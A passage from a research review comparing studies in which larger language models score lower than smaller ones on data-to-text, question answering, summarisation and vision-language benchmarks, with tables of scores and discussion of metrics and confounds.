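| Scores | BLEU, MoverScore, PARENT, BARTScore | SummaC-Conv, NEOverlap, AlignScore, QAFactEval |
| Result at high divergence | T5-base often level or ahead | larger model of each family ahead |

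Scores dropped as divergence rose in both studies, but only the November study compared models within a family. In the July study, T5-base differed from the larger models in design, training text and fine-tuning method, so its resilience may not come from its smaller size. The November result is more relevant to reversals within a family, and it gives no sign that divergence favours the smaller model. However, it covers only factual consistency, measured mostly against the reference texts, so it doesn't show whether divergence lowers a larger model's BLEU.

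The scoring can mislead, as one of the July examples shows. The input calls a restaurant "family friendly", and the human text says "child-friendly". T5-base, T5-large and Llama 2 7B all wrote "child friendly", while Llama 2 13B, the largest of the four, kept the input's wording. Mahapatra and Garain count this against it as a failure to notice that the human text diverges from the input, but judged against the data, it made the safest choice of the four.

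Researchers could separate the two effects by correcting the references in a test set and rescoring the existing outputs. If the larger model no longer scores lower, the scoring caused the reversal. If the reversal disappears only after the models are retrained on corrected texts, the training data caused it.

### Length and wording

A larger model may also lose points by writing more. The clearest evidence comes from question answering. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The larger models were ahead on 715 problems.

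Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with different instructions. In one version, Hakim asked for short answers, such as under 50 words for mathematics or a letter and one sentence for multiple choice. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and their median response fell from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, so their lead narrowed from 44.2 points to 14.8. When the prompt allowed only the answer, the large models scored 61.7%, which suggests that a little explanation helped them.

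The effect varied widely between benchmarks. The table gives the small models' lead in percentage points, with negative numbers where the large models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Usual prompt | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM, science and mathematics | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ, reading comprehension | 23.5 | 24.3 |
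| GSM8K, mathematics word problems | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes by elaborating too much. The experiment shows that the prompt affects the size comparison, but some of the gain may come from how the answers were marked. Responses were cut off at 512 tokens, and any response in which the marking program found no answer counted as wrong. A check of 200 random responses found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly. But the 115 problems are ones on which large models appeared to fail, so misread answers would be concentrated there.

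The choice of models also limits the result. Hakim picked the large models partly because they tend to over-explain, and treats the narrowing of the gap as an upper bound. Two of the four large models have only 32 and 67 billion parameters. The paper also mentions 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but lists only four.

Hakim did not test text generation, and little of this carries over directly to the fine-tuned models in Mahapatra and Garain's study. A long response to a question can bury or contradict the one correct answer, but a data-to-text output is usually a sentence or two with no reasoning. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how long the reference texts are. A prompted model lacks that training, so length is a more plausible cause of reversals among prompted models.

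BLEU gives lower scores to outputs that are longer or shorter than the reference. If an output repeats a 20-word reference exactly and then adds five more words, it scores 0.79, even if the addition is true. If it stops after the first 15 words, it scores 0.72. References average about 21 tokens in E2E and 14 in WikiTableText, so a few extra or missing words change the score noticeably, especially in WikiTableText.

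The length explanation is easy to check because SacreBLEU prints the ratio of output length to reference length with the score. If the larger model's ratio is further from 1 wherever it scores lower, length is a likely cause. For prompted models, researchers could also set the same word limit for every size and see whether the ranking changes.

### Differences between models in a family

A larger model may also score lower because its developer originally trained it on less text than the smaller models in its family, or tuned it differently. Developers also train some small models to imitate a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

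Pythia largely avoids this problem because its models were trained on the same text at every size. Comparisons of newer models are often much less controlled. O'Neill and colleagues' Llama series combines models of 1 and 3 billion parameters from Llama 3.2 with one of 8 billion from Llama 3.1. Hakim's Llama family has 11 members, released between July 2023 and December 2024, and only some are tuned to follow instructions. Two are Minitron models, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger Llama and distilling it. Any of these differences could cause scores to decline with size across such a group.

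*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that training on more text does not always help. In its experiments, fine-tuning at a given learning rate changed the weights by about the same amount regardless of how long the original training had lasted. If longer training makes a model harder to fine-tune, the same amount of change must do more damage to models that were trained for longer. A larger model could therefore score lower than a smaller one after fine-tuning if it had been trained on far more text.

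Overtraining is unlikely to explain Llama 2's reversals on E2E. Mahapatra and Garain give one figure for the whole family, almost 2 trillion training tokens. If both sizes were trained on that many, the 7-billion-parameter model had about 290 tokens per parameter and the 13-billion-parameter model about 150, so overtraining should have hurt the smaller one more.

Pythia's results so far don't show that identical training prevents reversals. When Mahapatra and colleagues fitted curves to AlignScore in February 2025, the exponential curve passed their test of fit on all five datasets for Pythia, but also for OPT, and on only two for BLOOM. A smooth overall trend can also hide small drops between neighbouring sizes.

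A better test would score Pythia's outputs with BLEU and the other similarity metrics. Pythia's eight sizes and the five datasets give 35 steps from one size to the next for each metric, as many as in the July 2024 study. If scores fell about as often as they did in that study, differences in the original training would not be needed to explain why a larger model can score lower.

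## Prompted models and comparisons across families

The reversals counted so far come mostly from fine-tuned models released between 2019 and 2023. In October 2026, Priyanka and colleagues prompted models from four current families (Gemma 4, Granite 4.2, Nemotron 3 and GPT-5) and compared them with two fine-tuned models, T5-large and T5-Gemma2. They tested all six systems on DART and the 2017 and 2020 releases of WebNLG (WebNLG17 and WebNLG20).

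Priyanka and colleagues used three examples per prompt because, when they tried zero to five with GPT-5 mini and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4, scores rose up to three and then declined. They turned the models' reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. They trained T5-large for up to 30 epochs, stopping early once its validation results no longer improved. T5-Gemma2 is an encoder-decoder model built from Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters in each half. They adapted it with LoRA after searching over ranks and learning rates.

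Priyanka and colleagues report that larger variants scored higher than smaller ones in every family, though the full GPT-5 gained so little over GPT-5 mini that they used the cheaper model for the main experiments. For the other families, they published scores only for the largest model. Neither the main tables nor the appendix lists scores by size, so readers can't tell how large the gains were or count any cases where a larger model scored lower. A general statement like this can obscure such cases, as Mahapatra and Garain's did.

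The missing scores would be valuable. The study lists three model sizes in each of six families, counting T5 and T5-Gemma2. If every size was tested on all three datasets, the study would provide 36 size steps per metric, one more than the July 2024 comparison.

### BLEU across families

| System | Parameters | Method | WebNLG17 | WebNLG20 | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.74 billion | full fine-tuning | 58.57 | 54.23 | 47.87 |
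| T5-Gemma2 | 4 + 4 billion | LoRA | 55.43 | 51.45 | 45.04 |
| Granite 4.2 | 30 billion | prompting | 52.86 | 51.89 | 42.81 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | prompting | 53.74 | 54.85 | 43.95 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion, 55 billion active | prompting | 55.51 | 53.99 | 45.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | undisclosed | prompting | 51.94 | 52.08 | 41.80 |

The smallest model, T5-large, has the highest BLEU on two of the three datasets. Nemotron 3 Ultra has over 700 times as many parameters but scores three points lower on WebNLG17, and their 95% intervals don't overlap (54.6 to 56.4 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 57.5 to 59.6 for T5-large). On WebNLG20, Gemma 4 scores 0.6 points higher than T5-large, which is within the margin of error.

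T5-large's advantage probably comes from its training on thousands of texts in the annotators' style, while the other models were given three such texts in each prompt. Its lead disappears on BLEURT, which is more tolerant of paraphrase. On WebNLG17, T5-large and Gemma 4 both score 0.820 and Nemotron 0.821, and on DART both prompted models are slightly ahead of T5-large.

Even among the prompted models, size only partly predicts scores. BLEU rises with size on WebNLG17, from Granite to Gemma to Nemotron, but on WebNLG20 Gemma scores higher than Nemotron, which has almost 18 times as many total parameters and nearly twice as many active ones.

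One result on DART looks wrong and may be a copying error. Nemotron and T5-Gemma2 have the same BLEU score and interval, and their ChrF++ scores, 62.82 and 62.83, also share an interval. Two such different systems are unlikely to match so closely. Nemotron's figures are more suspicious than T5-Gemma2's because its ChrF++ is higher than GPT-5 mini's on both WebNLG releases but lower on DART.

### Checking the same outputs against the graph

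The ranking changes when judges compare the outputs with the input graph. The table shows the percentage of WebNLG17 outputs that failed at least one of the three faithfulness questions, so lower is better.

| System | DeepSeek as judge | GLM as judge |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 17.5 | 12.1 |
| T5-Gemma2 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| Granite 4.2 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 8.5 | 3.5 |
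| GPT-5 mini | 9.2 | 3.4 |

Both fine-tuned models do worse than all four prompted ones. Within each group, the models still don't rank by size. Gemma fails about half as often as Nemotron under DeepSeek, and T5-Gemma2 fails more often than T5-large, which is about a tenth of its size.

Human annotation suggests that the judges exaggerate the gap between T5-large and Nemotron. On a sample of 110 graphs, DeepSeek found faults in 21 of T5-large's outputs and 6 of Nemotron's. The annotators found faults in 14 and 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36 in a paired sign test). All nine of Nemotron's faults were plausible additions, which the judges rarely detect.

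The two models make different kinds of faults, and this difference is much less likely to be due to chance. Ten of T5-large's outputs contained contradictions or garbled names, while none of Nemotron's did (p = 0.002 in the same kind of test). T5-large also left out a triple in 11 outputs, and Nemotron in only one. Someone who needs every fact reported correctly would therefore have reason to prefer Nemotron, despite its lower BLEU. However, only one researcher labelled the outputs, and a second settled the disputed cases while able to see the judges' explanations, which may have influenced the decisions.

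The gap is also wider for longer inputs. With a single triple, DeepSeek flagged faithfulness failures in 4.6% of T5-large's outputs and 2.6% of Nemotron's. With five triples, the rates were 30.9% and 12.5%, and the share of outputs with a missing triple was 34.3% for T5-large and 6.8% for Nemotron. A small fine-tuned model may be adequate for very short inputs but a poor choice for longer ones.

BLEU and similar metrics are poor indicators of these errors. On WebNLG17, the reference-based metrics had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.92 with one another, but only 0.06 to 0.36 with the judges' faithfulness scores. BLEURT correlated most strongly with the judges' scores. These correlations are low partly because most outputs, even T5-large's, pass all three questions, which leaves few differences for any metric to predict. The judges agreed moderately well on the fine-tuned models' outputs (Cohen's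 kappa of 0.62 and 0.68) but less on the prompted models' (0.32 to 0.45), so small gaps between prompted models mean little.

Each prompted model produced its outputs in a single run, and a second run could change the order of models with close scores. Letting the models reason might also change it.

### Prompted models of the same family

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, published the scores by size that the October study lacks. They gave nine open-weight models 2,847 sets of triples on Czech and Slovak subjects, nearly two thirds of them with swapped or invented facts. Each model wrote texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Two language-model judges, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated faithfulness and fluency from 1 to 5. Two of the families include more than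 one size:

| Model | Faithfulness, Kimi | Faithfulness, DeepSeek | Fluency, Kimi | Fluency, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2 billion | 4.12 | 3.88 | 2.84 | 2.89 |
| Gemma 4, 4 billion | 4.46 | 4.35 | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 4.94 | 4.71 | 3.76 | 3.85 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 4.84 | 4.67 | 4.13 | 4.18 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 4.90 | 4.77 | 4.15 | 4.16 |

The larger model scores higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception, a drop of 0.02 in Qwen's fluency under DeepSeek, is within the margin of error. Qwen's gains are small, perhaps because the 122-billion-parameter model has only 10 billion active parameters, almost the same number as the smaller model.

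Much of the benefit of size in this study comes from Upper Sorbian, the hardest language. With Kimi as the judge, the three smallest models, which come from different families, averaged 4.70 for faithfulness in English, and the two largest averaged 4.97. In Upper Sorbian the averages were 1.43 and 4.85, because the small models often failed to write in the language at all.

Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, where the model has to draw conclusions from the data. Each model received 100 invented tables of 15 rows and wrote 20 statements about each, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". It then wrote Python code to test whether its statements were true. Human annotators checked the statements for 30 tables per model.

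| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables left after checking | 86 | 94 | 78 | 95 |
| Statements true, by the model's own code | 48.7% | 71.3% | 87.3% | 93.8% |
| Statements true, by human annotators | 56.3% | 75.3% | 92.3% | 96.5% |
| Table columns mentioned | 87.8% | 94.8% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Repetition of the same quantifier words (lower is better) | 0.805 | 0.948 | 0.890 | 0.822 |

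Accuracy rises with size in both families, and human annotators confirm this. Their judgments matter because a weak model also writes unreliable code for checking statements. For example, Llama 8B's code sometimes treated "most" as "all" and so marked true statements as false.

Across seven measures and two families, the larger model does worse in four of 14 comparisons. One is a drop of 0.001 in the share of statements that refer only to things in the table. Two concern how often the statements return to the same columns, and one of these, for Llama, disappears when all 100 tables are counted, including those that later dropped out. The clearest is that Llama's 70-billion-parameter model repeats quantifier words more than the 8-billion one, though its statements are true far more often.

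*The Mighty ToRR*, a broader 2025 benchmark of table tasks that include writing text, also found that larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, but the average difference between family members was only 0.07. That average does not separate text generation from the other tasks.

Reversals therefore look rarer among prompted models than in the July 2024 tables, where the score fell at about one step in four. But the prompted models also increase in size by much bigger steps. In the July 2024 tables, no model had more than 3.3 times the parameters of the next smaller one. Among the prompted models, the ratio is nearly 8 from the middle to the largest Gemma, about 9 for Llama 3.1, almost 14 for Qwen3.5 by total count and 6 for GPT-OSS. A bigger step should produce a bigger gain, which random variation is less likely to reverse, so we can't tell from these studies whether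 prompting itself makes reversals less common.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Scores follow model size much less closely across families than within one. In Eida and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS 20B made true statements 92.3% of the time by the human count, compared with 75.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Eida and colleagues warn that family, size and reasoning are confounded, since the GPT-OSS models reason before they answer and the Llama models do not.

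GPT-OSS 20B also failed to complete the process for 22 of the 100 tables. If each missing table counted as having no true statements, GPT-OSS 20B would score 68% and Llama 70B would score 67% when checked by the models' own code. That rule is harsh because some tables dropped out only when the checking code failed. Still, a user who needs a result for every table would see a much smaller advantage for GPT-OSS 20B than the published accuracies suggest.

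In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse on tables too recent to have been in their training data. They collected Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025 and compared them with tables from an older benchmark, LoTNLG. The study doesn't include two sizes of any model family, so it has no reversals to count. Human annotators marked errors in 250 statements per model from each set of tables. The figures below show how many passages they marked as incorrect.

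| Model | Parameters | Older tables | New tables, same mix of topics | New tables, balanced topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 67 | 49 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 83 | 58 | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | 68 | 46 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 82 | 73 | 76 |

Gemma made fewer errors than Llama 3.3 and Qwen on all three sets, with less than 40% of their parameters. Some of that lead may be because Gemma reported simple facts more often than the other models when they could choose what kind of statement to write. Simple facts are easier to get right than totals or rankings, and an error count alone gives no credit for attempting more informative statements.

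The automatic scores from the same study are a poor substitute for the human counts. The correlation with the annotators was only 0.11 for TAPEX, a model trained to classify whether a table supports a statement, and 0.53 for Llama 3.3 used as a judge.

The smaller model also beat the larger one in other pairs. Qwen3.5 9B scored higher for faithfulness than Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, with both of the judges that Kochelka and colleagues used (4.84 against 4.77 with Kimi). In *The Mighty ToRR*, Qwen2 72B beat Llama 3.1 405B.

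Families can also differ greatly at the same size. *RSAT* (2026) studied small models that reason about tables and attribute their steps to the data. Qwen's faithfulness score was far above Llama's at about 1.5 billion parameters (0.847 against 0.480), but the gap narrowed at 3 billion (0.946 against 0.735) and almost closed at 7 to 8 billion (0.977 against 0.972). Faithfulness rose with size in both families, but Llama's score for avoiding redundant steps fell from 0.967 to 0.865 at 3 billion before rising to 1.000 at 8 billion.

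### Separating size, training method and model generation

T5-large and Nemotron 3 Ultra differ in size, training method and release date, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Comparisons between models of the same size are more informative about the effect of training.

Merimi and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA before and after fine-tuning it with QLoRA on 5,000 ToTTo examples. With one worked example in the prompt, fine-tuning raised BLEU from 21.5 to 24.2, but the gain was not significant when they compared individual sentences. The inference score for faithfulness fell significantly, from 0.63 to 0.36. In a manual check with three worked examples, 14 of 30 outputs were faithful before fine-tuning and 8 of 30 afterwards, though 30 outputs are too few to be sure of that drop.

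Fine-tuning again leads to higher BLEU and more factual errors, as in the comparison between T5-large and the prompted models, but here the size is the same. This suggests that the training method could account for a good part of the difference between T5-large and the prompted models.

However, fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less faithful. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) covers weather forecasts, ice hockey games, phone specifications, Wikidata entries and health charts, all without reference texts. It compares three versions of two small models, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 billion): one prompted without examples, one fine-tuned on WebNLG, and one distilled from a larger model's texts about these kinds of data.

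The distilled version had the lowest error rate on all five kinds of data in both families, according to two language-model judges. The distilled 1.7-billion-parameter models also beat a much larger fine-tuned model on two of the five and did about as well on the other three. Training data can therefore make up for a large difference in size. Song and colleagues' result still depends on a large model, because the small ones learned from its texts.

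FreshTab makes a similar comparison between two models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The distilled model made fewer errors than Llama 3.3 on two of the three sets of tables and more on the third. On the tables with balanced topics, it returned nothing usable in 7 to 10% of cases, depending on the prompt, while Llama 3.3 almost always produced an answer. Onderková and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that reaches a dead end.

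The effect of model generation is harder to isolate. Priyanka and colleagues list a 2023 result for GPT-3 on WebNLG17, a BLEU of 20.4, while GPT-5 mini scored 51.9. That gain of over 31 points reflects both a newer model and a better prompt, since GPT-3 had a one-line instruction and no examples. When Priyanka and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same short instruction, it sometimes treated the markers in the input as entity names or added comments about the data. Their longer prompt eliminated these recurring errors, so some of the apparent progress between generations comes from the instructions.

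## How often larger models do worse on other tasks

Larger models usually score higher on other tasks too, but published rates of exceptions range from about 4% to 61%. Mahapatra and Garain's similarity scores fell at 23% of steps up in model size, which is within this range. Much of the spread comes from researchers counting different things.

### Irregular improvement on 46 tasks

The highest rate comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to test prompted language models, including yes/no reading questions and common-sense sentence completion. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). They sorted the other 28 into five classes: inverse, non-monotonic, trendless (no clear direction), noisy (improving, but with a lot of scatter) and breakthrough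 (improving along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate).

The remaining 61% is therefore not a rate of reversals, because models still improve on the noisy and breakthrough tasks. The curves also don't plot performance against parameter count. Their horizontal axis is pretraining loss, the prediction error on ordinary text, and a task counts as predictable if its results lie close to a curve such as

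error rate = ε − k × exp(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Loss depends on the training text as well as the size of the model, so a step along this axis need not be a size step.

A task's class can change with the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared results from Gadre and colleagues with results from Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both projects had used. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was non-monotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The projects used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, the yes/no reading test, improved in Gadre's results but looked trendless in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses. For the same reason, a trend could be hard to see in a model family with only two or three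 similar sizes.

Multiple-choice scoring adds further irregularity. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to a few specific wrong answers as well as to the right one. A larger model can therefore give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still choose a wrong answer, as happened with the comma in the example about John E. Blaha. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that a well-chosen metric removes only some of the irregularity.

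### The search for inverse scaling

The best-known exceptions come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest's two rounds drew 99 submissions, of which eleven won third prizes and none met the criteria for a first or second prize. The organisers checked the trends on several private model series so that entrants could not pick examples that suited one family. They also had people answer a sample of each task's questions, because a dataset with wrong answers marked as right would almost certainly show inverse scaling. People agreed with the marked answers at least 98% of the time.

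McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. Four of the tasks gave an instruction that conflicted with something the model had memorised, such as a famous quotation. Another four contained an easier "distractor" task that a model could confuse with the real one. Two gave solved examples that were correct but misleading, and one involved a logical error that people also make.

Rounding shows how a distractor could work. Suppose a model must round 12.3456 to three significant figures, and the options are 12.3, which is correct, and 12.346, which is rounded to three decimal places instead. A small model that has learned neither kind of rounding will guess. A medium-sized model that has learned only about decimal places will keep choosing 12.346 and do worse than chance. A large model that has also learned about significant figures will choose 12.3. Accuracy would therefore fall and then rise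 as models grow.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion for the largest model in the contest's original evaluation. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for Prompt Injection, where it shows loss, so lower is better.

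| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Wei and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine: use a new meaning given for a symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | inverse |
| Into the Unknown: choose the information that would help | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | inverse |
| Pattern Matching Suppression: break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | inverse |
| Prompt Injection: ignore a later instruction (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | inverse |
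| Sig Figs: round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, not its result | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Negation QA: answer a question with "not" added | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap: give a famous quotation a new ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens: draw a valid logical conclusion | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
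| Resisting Correction: repeat a sentence, errors included | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra: calculate despite misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | positive |

Wei and colleagues concluded that only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. That count may be too high, since only Redefine gets worse at every size step. The other ten tasks all improve from 62 to 540 billion parameters, though two improve by less than one point.

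But the recovery is often incomplete. The 540-billion-parameter model does worse than the 1-billion-parameter model on eight of the eleven tasks, including four of the six U-shaped tasks. The smallest model is also an imperfect baseline, because Google trained it on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion.

Wei and colleagues call the distractor explanation speculative and did not test it directly. They found that one solved example in the prompt turned all four inverse trends into U-shaped or flat ones, which fits the idea that the models had mistaken one task for another. Adding worked reasoning to the example usually helped further, but on Sig Figs the largest model's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 32.5%. The reasoning may not have caused the drop, because the scoring also changed, from comparing the probabilities of the options to matching a written answer.

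Since then, researchers have looked for declines on ordinary tests, as Hakim did, and along dimensions other than model size. In 2025 Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still lists the variety of scaling patterns as a major obstacle to extrapolating task performance.

### Vision-language models

The largest recent count covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families, with 1 to 241 billion parameters. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, without examples or step-by-step reasoning.

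Saxena and colleagues divided the benchmarks into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or assembling a jigsaw, and compared every pair of models within a family. They kept the 222 subtasks with at least 20 questions, which gave 10,434 comparisons across 47 pairs of models. The larger model scored higher in 74.8% of the comparisons and tied or scored lower in the other 25.2%.

A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the smaller model had at least five more correct answers than the larger one. This happened in 375 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model led by at least five correct answers in 5,000 comparisons, and neither model led by that much in nearly half of the comparisons.

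They checked whether a lead could be luck with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each such question is like a coin toss. For example, on the jigsaw subtask, Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model was right on 45 of these questions and its 30-billion-parameter model on 9. A split that uneven would happen by luck less than once in a million tries.

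Of the 375 cases, 133 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but with 10,434 comparisons, hundreds could be significant by chance. After Saxena and colleagues corrected for this, 16 cases remained, against 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model was significantly better. Many subtasks have too few questions to reveal a modest difference, so 16 probably understates the number of real reversals, but the larger model still did better far more often.

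The jigsaw example also depends on the definition of size. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts with only 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model that beat it. But the same 4-billion-parameter model also beat a dense 32-billion-parameter one on jigsaws by 22 percentage points, so mixture-of-experts models do not explain the whole pattern. Among dense models alone, 193 of 5,550 comparisons (3.5%) count as inverse, almost the same rate as among all models.

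Cases make up 5.9% of comparisons between one model and the next larger one (197 of 3,330), but only 1.4% of comparisons between the smallest and largest models in a family (9 of 666). Few are part of a long decline. In 87% of the combinations of family and subtask with at least one case, accuracy goes both up and down as models grow. Some of these swings are measured on very few questions. For example, InternVL's accuracy on the mechanics of materials, a subtask with only 29 questions, falls from 62.1% to 27.6% with its largest model.

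When Saxena and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases. The leads were likely to shrink somewhat anyway, because they had chosen cases with large gaps. The smaller model also became less accurate in 251 cases, so the larger model's improvement explains only part of the change.

Accuracy on whole benchmarks is more comparable to the data-to-text results. In Saxena and colleagues' tables, accuracy falls at 9 of 135 size steps (7%), counting even the smallest drop. Similarity scores in Mahapatra and Garain's study fell more than three times as often. Step size is unlikely to be the main reason, since ten of the 15 steps between vision-language models multiply the parameter count by 1.75 to 3, much as in the data-to-text study. Scoring may matter more, since most of the benchmark questions have fixed answers,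 which avoids BLEU's sensitivity to wording. But the vision-language models are also newer, and Saxena and colleagues prompted them instead of fine-tuning them.

### Two studies of generated text

Two studies from 2026 cover tasks closer to data-to-text generation, in which models write from long inputs. Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026), in *CineSubBench*, gave models the subtitles of entire films. The models wrote a plot premise, a synopsis and a key message, which another language model compared with reference texts and rated from 1 to 5. They also predicted each film's genres, a suitable minimum age and its official rating in ten countries. Nayeem and colleagues compared three sizes of Ministral, a family from the French company Mistral:

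| Measure | 3 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written texts, average rating | 2.25 | 2.55 | 2.78 |
| Genre, F1 (%) | 56.7 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| Suitable age, average error in years (lower is better) | 2.42 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| Country ratings, exact matches (%) | 22.5 | 36.6 | 35.6 |

The written texts improve with both increases in model size, but the two classification scores peak at 8 billion parameters and then drop by 1.9 and 1.0 points. Nayeem and colleagues give no margin of error for these drops. When they compared the same model's genre scores in different languages, the margins were about one to two points either way, so either drop could be due to chance. The gains of 10 and 14 points from 3 to 8 billion parameters are much less likely to be.

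Results for larger models are less favourable in news summarisation. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), 13 models summarised groups of articles about the same event. The study is mainly about political bias, but it also reports ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and AlignScore, which measures factual support.

| Family | Sizes, billions | ROUGE-L | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
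| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.156, 0.166, 0.168, 0.168 | 0.415, 0.445, 0.450, 0.436 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 0.154, 0.165, 0.163, 0.160 | 0.357, 0.398, 0.414, 0.455 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5, 3, 7, 32, 72 | 0.145, 0.155, 0.158, 0.150, 0.146 | 0.364, 0.417, 0.473, 0.444, 0.429 |

Gemma's ROUGE-L rises and then levels off, while Llama's peaks at 3 billion parameters and Qwen's at 7 billion. When BERTScore is also counted, scores fall in 13 of 30 comparisons between neighbouring sizes. From the smallest model in each family to the next, all nine scores rise.

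No human-written summaries were available, so Huang and colleagues compared the outputs with the articles themselves. A model that copies the articles' sentences can therefore score higher on ROUGE-L than one that rewrites them. This could explain why Llama's ROUGE-L falls while its AlignScore keeps rising. It is a weaker explanation for Qwen, whose AlignScore also falls after 7 billion parameters.

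### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Source | Unit counted | Exception | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues, subtasks | two models of one family on one subtask | smaller model ahead by at least five questions | 375 of 10,434 (3.6%) |
| Saxena and colleagues, benchmarks | size step on one benchmark | any drop in accuracy | 9 of 135 (7%) |
| Hakim | question | small models more accurate on average | 115 of 1,485 (7.7%) |
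| Mahapatra and Garain | size step on one dataset by one similarity metric | any drop | 40 of 175 (23%) |
| Nayeem and colleagues | size step by one measure | any worsening | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Wei and colleagues | prize-winning task | still labelled inverse with PaLM | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Huang and colleagues | size step by one metric | any drop | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Lourie and colleagues | task | no smooth, predictable improvement as loss falls | 28 of 46 (61%) |

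One set of answers can produce several of these rates. Suppose two models take a benchmark of four tasks, each with 25 questions. On each of the first three tasks, the larger model gets eight questions right that the smaller one missed, and misses three that the smaller one got right. On the fourth, those numbers are three and four. The larger model does worse on 13% of the questions and 25% of the tasks, but scores higher on the benchmark as a whole. If a task counts as worse only when the larger model scores at least five questions lower, it does worse on none of the tasks.

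Counting pairs of models also distorts the result, because one weak score can appear in many pairs. InternVL's 30-billion-parameter model did badly at detecting fake images, and all five smaller models in its family beat it by enough to count, which accounts for five of the 375 cases. The contest's organisers chose their eleven tasks because larger models did worse on them, so four out of eleven is not an estimate of how often ordinary tasks show inverse scaling.

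### Features that recur among the exceptions

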